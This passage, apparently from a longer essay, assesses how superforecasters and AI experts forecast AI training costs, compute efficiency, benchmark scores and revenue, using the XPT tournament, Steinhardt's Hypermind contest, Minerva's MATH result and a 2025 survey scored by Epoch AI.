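$35 million × 2^(26 ÷ 8.4) ≈ $300 million

xAI spent more than that on Grok 4 in 2025. For 2030, superforecasters and experts both expected the dearest run to cost between $100 million and $180 million, according to Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper (2023), in *Language models surprised us*.

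Some teams justified these numbers by writing that training costs had been stable at about $10 million for several years and that big companies were cutting back. Others thought a shortage of text would keep language models small, or that recent spending had been partly about status. Caution was understandable in mid-2022, when technology shares had fallen so far that even Cotra thought a $1 billion run by 2025 had become less likely. But the $10 million figure described published models, and the most expensive run under way was secret. A shortage of text didn't prevent larger training runs either, as DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 50 times as much text as GPT-3.

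Discussion made the experts' spending forecasts less accurate. The experts started much higher than the superforecasters and came down, while the superforecasters moved up only a little. Lukas Finnveden, who pointed this out in the comments on Cotra and Piper's article, thought even the experts' initial forecasts were too low. Kokotajlo suspected groupthink among superforecasters, who may defer to each other because they know how accurate the group usually is.

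Some evidence supports his suspicion. Over the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' estimates of when advanced AI would arrive shrank by 38%, while the spread of AI experts' estimates grew by 35%. But a team that shares good information should also converge, so the narrowing alone isn't evidence of a mistake.

They did better on chips. xAI got only 1.4 times their median FLOP per dollar for Grok 4. This comparison is generous to them, though, because the question was about the retail price of the chip alone. By that measure, Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, six times the median forecast for 2024 and outside the superforecasters' 90% range.

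The forecasters expected efficiency to improve faster than Cotra did, but they still underestimated it. They predicted that the compute needed would halve every 1.6 years, which gives a 9-fold gain over five years. Cotra's assumption gives 5.7-fold, and the actual gain in language models was about 240-fold. Part of the gap arises because the question covered only image classification. But even there, an Epoch AI analysis from December 2022 found that the compute needed had been halving every nine months.

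### The superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

Hadshar put the tournament's inputs into Cotra's model but kept Cotra's compute requirement. The table gives the chance that a developer could afford the compute for transformative AI by each date.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters' median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
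| Superforecasters' most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters' most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Hadshar's companion post on timelines puts the median at about 2080 instead of 2090. A rough calculation with Cotra's medium-horizon requirement, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods, shows where such a late date comes from. She capped the efficiency gain for that anchor at 1,000-fold, which leaves 3 × 10³¹ FLOP to buy. The superforecasters' figures for 2024 give a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

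doublings needed = log₂(3 × 10³¹ ÷ 2.5 × 10²⁵) ≈ 20

The compute a dollar buys doubles every 4.1 years on their forecasts, and spending doubles every 8.4 years:

doublings per year = 1 ÷ 4.1 + 1 ÷ 8.4 ≈ 0.36

20 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 56 years

That gives about 2080. Efficiency hardly matters in this calculation, because at one halving every 1.6 years it reaches its ceiling after 16 years. When Hadshar slowed the superforecasters' efficiency forecast to one halving every 2.7 years, the results also barely changed. Slow growth in spending pushed the date back the most.

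In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. The survey set a very high bar for transformative AI, defining it as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. The superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. Their answers were not very stable, since about 38% of them agreed that AGI would arrive by the end of 2072, but only 26% had given it even odds by 2070.

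In the tournament, the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, against 2046 for the AI experts. The definition required a single system that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test, answer interview-level programming questions and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%, but it is too early to score these forecasts or the ones for advanced AI.

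### Test scores and the Olympiad

The forecasts of AI's abilities could be checked sooner. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, out of 172 by the Forecasting Research Institute's count. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four questions about AI. These included questions about MATH, a set of high-school competition problems that require a written answer, and QuALITY, a test of whether a model understands long passages. Another asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

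| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four. The results are not fully independent evidence, because a general improvement in language models would raise all the scores together. The Olympiad forecasts were still far off. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems.

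The AI experts did better on these questions, but across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The participants also weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50.

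### The jump on MATH

Forecasters had already underestimated progress on some benchmarks. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score on several benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected the best MATH score to rise from 7% to about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the result was 68%. Progress on a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images, however, was slower than they predicted.

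The prize money came to about $20 per person per question, and the platform limited how wide a range people could enter, but these weaknesses don't fully explain the miss. Steinhardt also paid an experienced forecasting group about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit, and the group gave roughly a 25% chance of a score above 50% in 2026. Steinhardt had found the Hypermind crowd's forecast of 52% for 2025 surprisingly high.

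The whole jump came from one paper, on Google's Minerva model, published on 29 June 2022, a day before the contest's deadline. Google's researchers trained the company's existing PaLM model further on text full of mathematics. They then had it write out its working on each problem many times and took the most common answer. PaLM had solved 8.8% of the problems. Minerva solved 33.6% with a single attempt at each and 50.3% when the researchers used its most common answer.

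Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, puts the mathematical text at 26 billion tokens. For a model with 540 billion parameters, the extra training comes to:

6 × 540 billion × 26 billion ≈ 8 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 3% of the compute Google had used to train PaLM. Someone who knew exactly how much companies would spend on training in 2022 would still not have predicted Minerva. The paper that introduced the MATH test had said that scores were rising so slowly with model size that, on this trend, real progress would need better algorithms as well as scale. This was correct, and better methods arrived within a year and a half.

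By June 2023 the record had risen again, to 69.6%, after OpenAI researchers gave GPT-4 further training on step-by-step solutions. Steinhardt roughly estimates that about 11 points of the gain came from GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva and another 8 from the step-by-step solutions, minus one because GPT-4 had less specialised mathematical training. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU came mainly from scale. Training compute therefore mattered much more that year than it had for Minerva.

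Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022, and this time he did well. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, did slightly better, but the Hypermind forecasters missed badly on MMLU for a second year.

### Did low spending forecasts lead to low score forecasts?

The XPT's participants did not calculate their benchmark forecasts from their compute forecasts. The organisers asked the questions separately, and nobody had to predict the score of a model trained for $35 million. But people who expect small training runs may well expect weak models, so one mistake about training spending could have caused both sets of errors.

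For scores up to 2024, the arithmetic counts against this explanation:

$35 million × 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

GPT-4's training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It cost more than $35 million because OpenAI bought its compute earlier, when a dollar bought less. Multiplying two medians is crude, and the largest run with a published estimate by the end of 2024, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, used about twice as much. Even so, the superforecasters' estimates were consistent with a model of roughly GPT-4's size by 2024, and GPT-4 was within four points of expert level on MMLU. They gave the MMLU outcome a 7.2% chance because they didn't expect that much compute to produce such a good model.

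Their first-round forecasts for MATH are further evidence of this. Superforecasters put their 95th percentile for 2024 at 55%, when Minerva had just scored 50%. Steinhardt thinks they missed the Minerva result, perhaps because they were short of time, while the AI experts had seen it. Anyone who still thought the record was 7% would have forecast too low a score, whatever they believed about budgets.

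The experts also lowered their spending forecasts during the tournament, yet AI experts gave higher probabilities to the scores that models achieved. This comparison is weak because most of the people in the expert spending figures were not AI specialists. Comparing each person's spending forecast with their own score forecasts would be a better test, but the institute's summary gives only group results.

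Reasoning models made benchmark scores depend even less on spending on the largest training run. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1 solved 94.8% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, compared with 60.3% for its ordinary model, GPT-4o. Developers changed several things within a few months, including test-time compute and the amount of post-training, so Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* can't attribute the faster progress since then to any one change. None of these changes required the largest training run to cost more. Reasoning models also won the Olympiad medals.

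Adjusting too little from current figures explains both errors better. Hadshar reports that people with low spending forecasts started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. If they treated the latest published benchmark score the same way, their benchmark forecasts would also have been too low, because costs and scores were both growing quickly and the public record was out of date. This approach produces smaller errors in fields that change slowly.

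Some of the missing information was also private. A participant in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest commented on Steinhardt's review that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

### Trend lines and the forecasts for 2025

The institute compared participants' forecasts with two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters, expert or not, did not beat either rule. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

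This is partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, such as nuclear attacks, or quantities that change slowly. The result doesn't prove that a trend line would have done well on AI. On MATH in 2021 there was hardly a trend to extend, and a line drawn through GPT-3's score would have fallen far short of Minerva's.

On spending, a trend line would have done much better than the superforecasters. Sevilla and colleagues had found that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year, the cost of a run would grow about threefold a year. Starting from GPT-3's $4 million in 2020, that gives a cost for 2025 of:

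$4 million × 3⁵ ≈ $1 billion

This is twice what Grok 4 cost. The superforecasters' medians imply about $40 million for that year, a twelfth of the actual cost. But forecasters had to choose the right trend, because anyone who extended OpenAI's older 3.4-month doubling from the same starting point would have expected a run costing well over $100 billion.

People who forecast AI progress a few years later, with more results to go on, came much closer. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey, run from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared their median answers with what happened.

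| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

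The forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on the other two. The mix of errors is a good sign, because the earlier forecasts had been too low on nearly every test of language models.

The forecasting horizon doesn't explain the improvement, because the first deadline in Steinhardt's contest was also less than a year away. The survey's respondents probably followed AI more closely, as 73% reported professional or academic experience in it. Later respondents also had an advantage that the 2021 forecasters lacked, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, which showed them much of the coming jump. The worst miss was on Cybench, where many respondents reasoned from the tasks' difficulty instead of extending the trend. Some also expected companies to hide high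 scores in cybersecurity.

Respondents did worse at forecasting revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was several months old. Epoch AI calculates that respondents who tripled a more current figure of $6.4 billion would still have reached only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold from that figure.

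*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, partly to find indicators that predict later outcomes. So far, short-range accuracy has done little to show who is right about the long run. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to do every job better than humans by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. In the XPT, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100.
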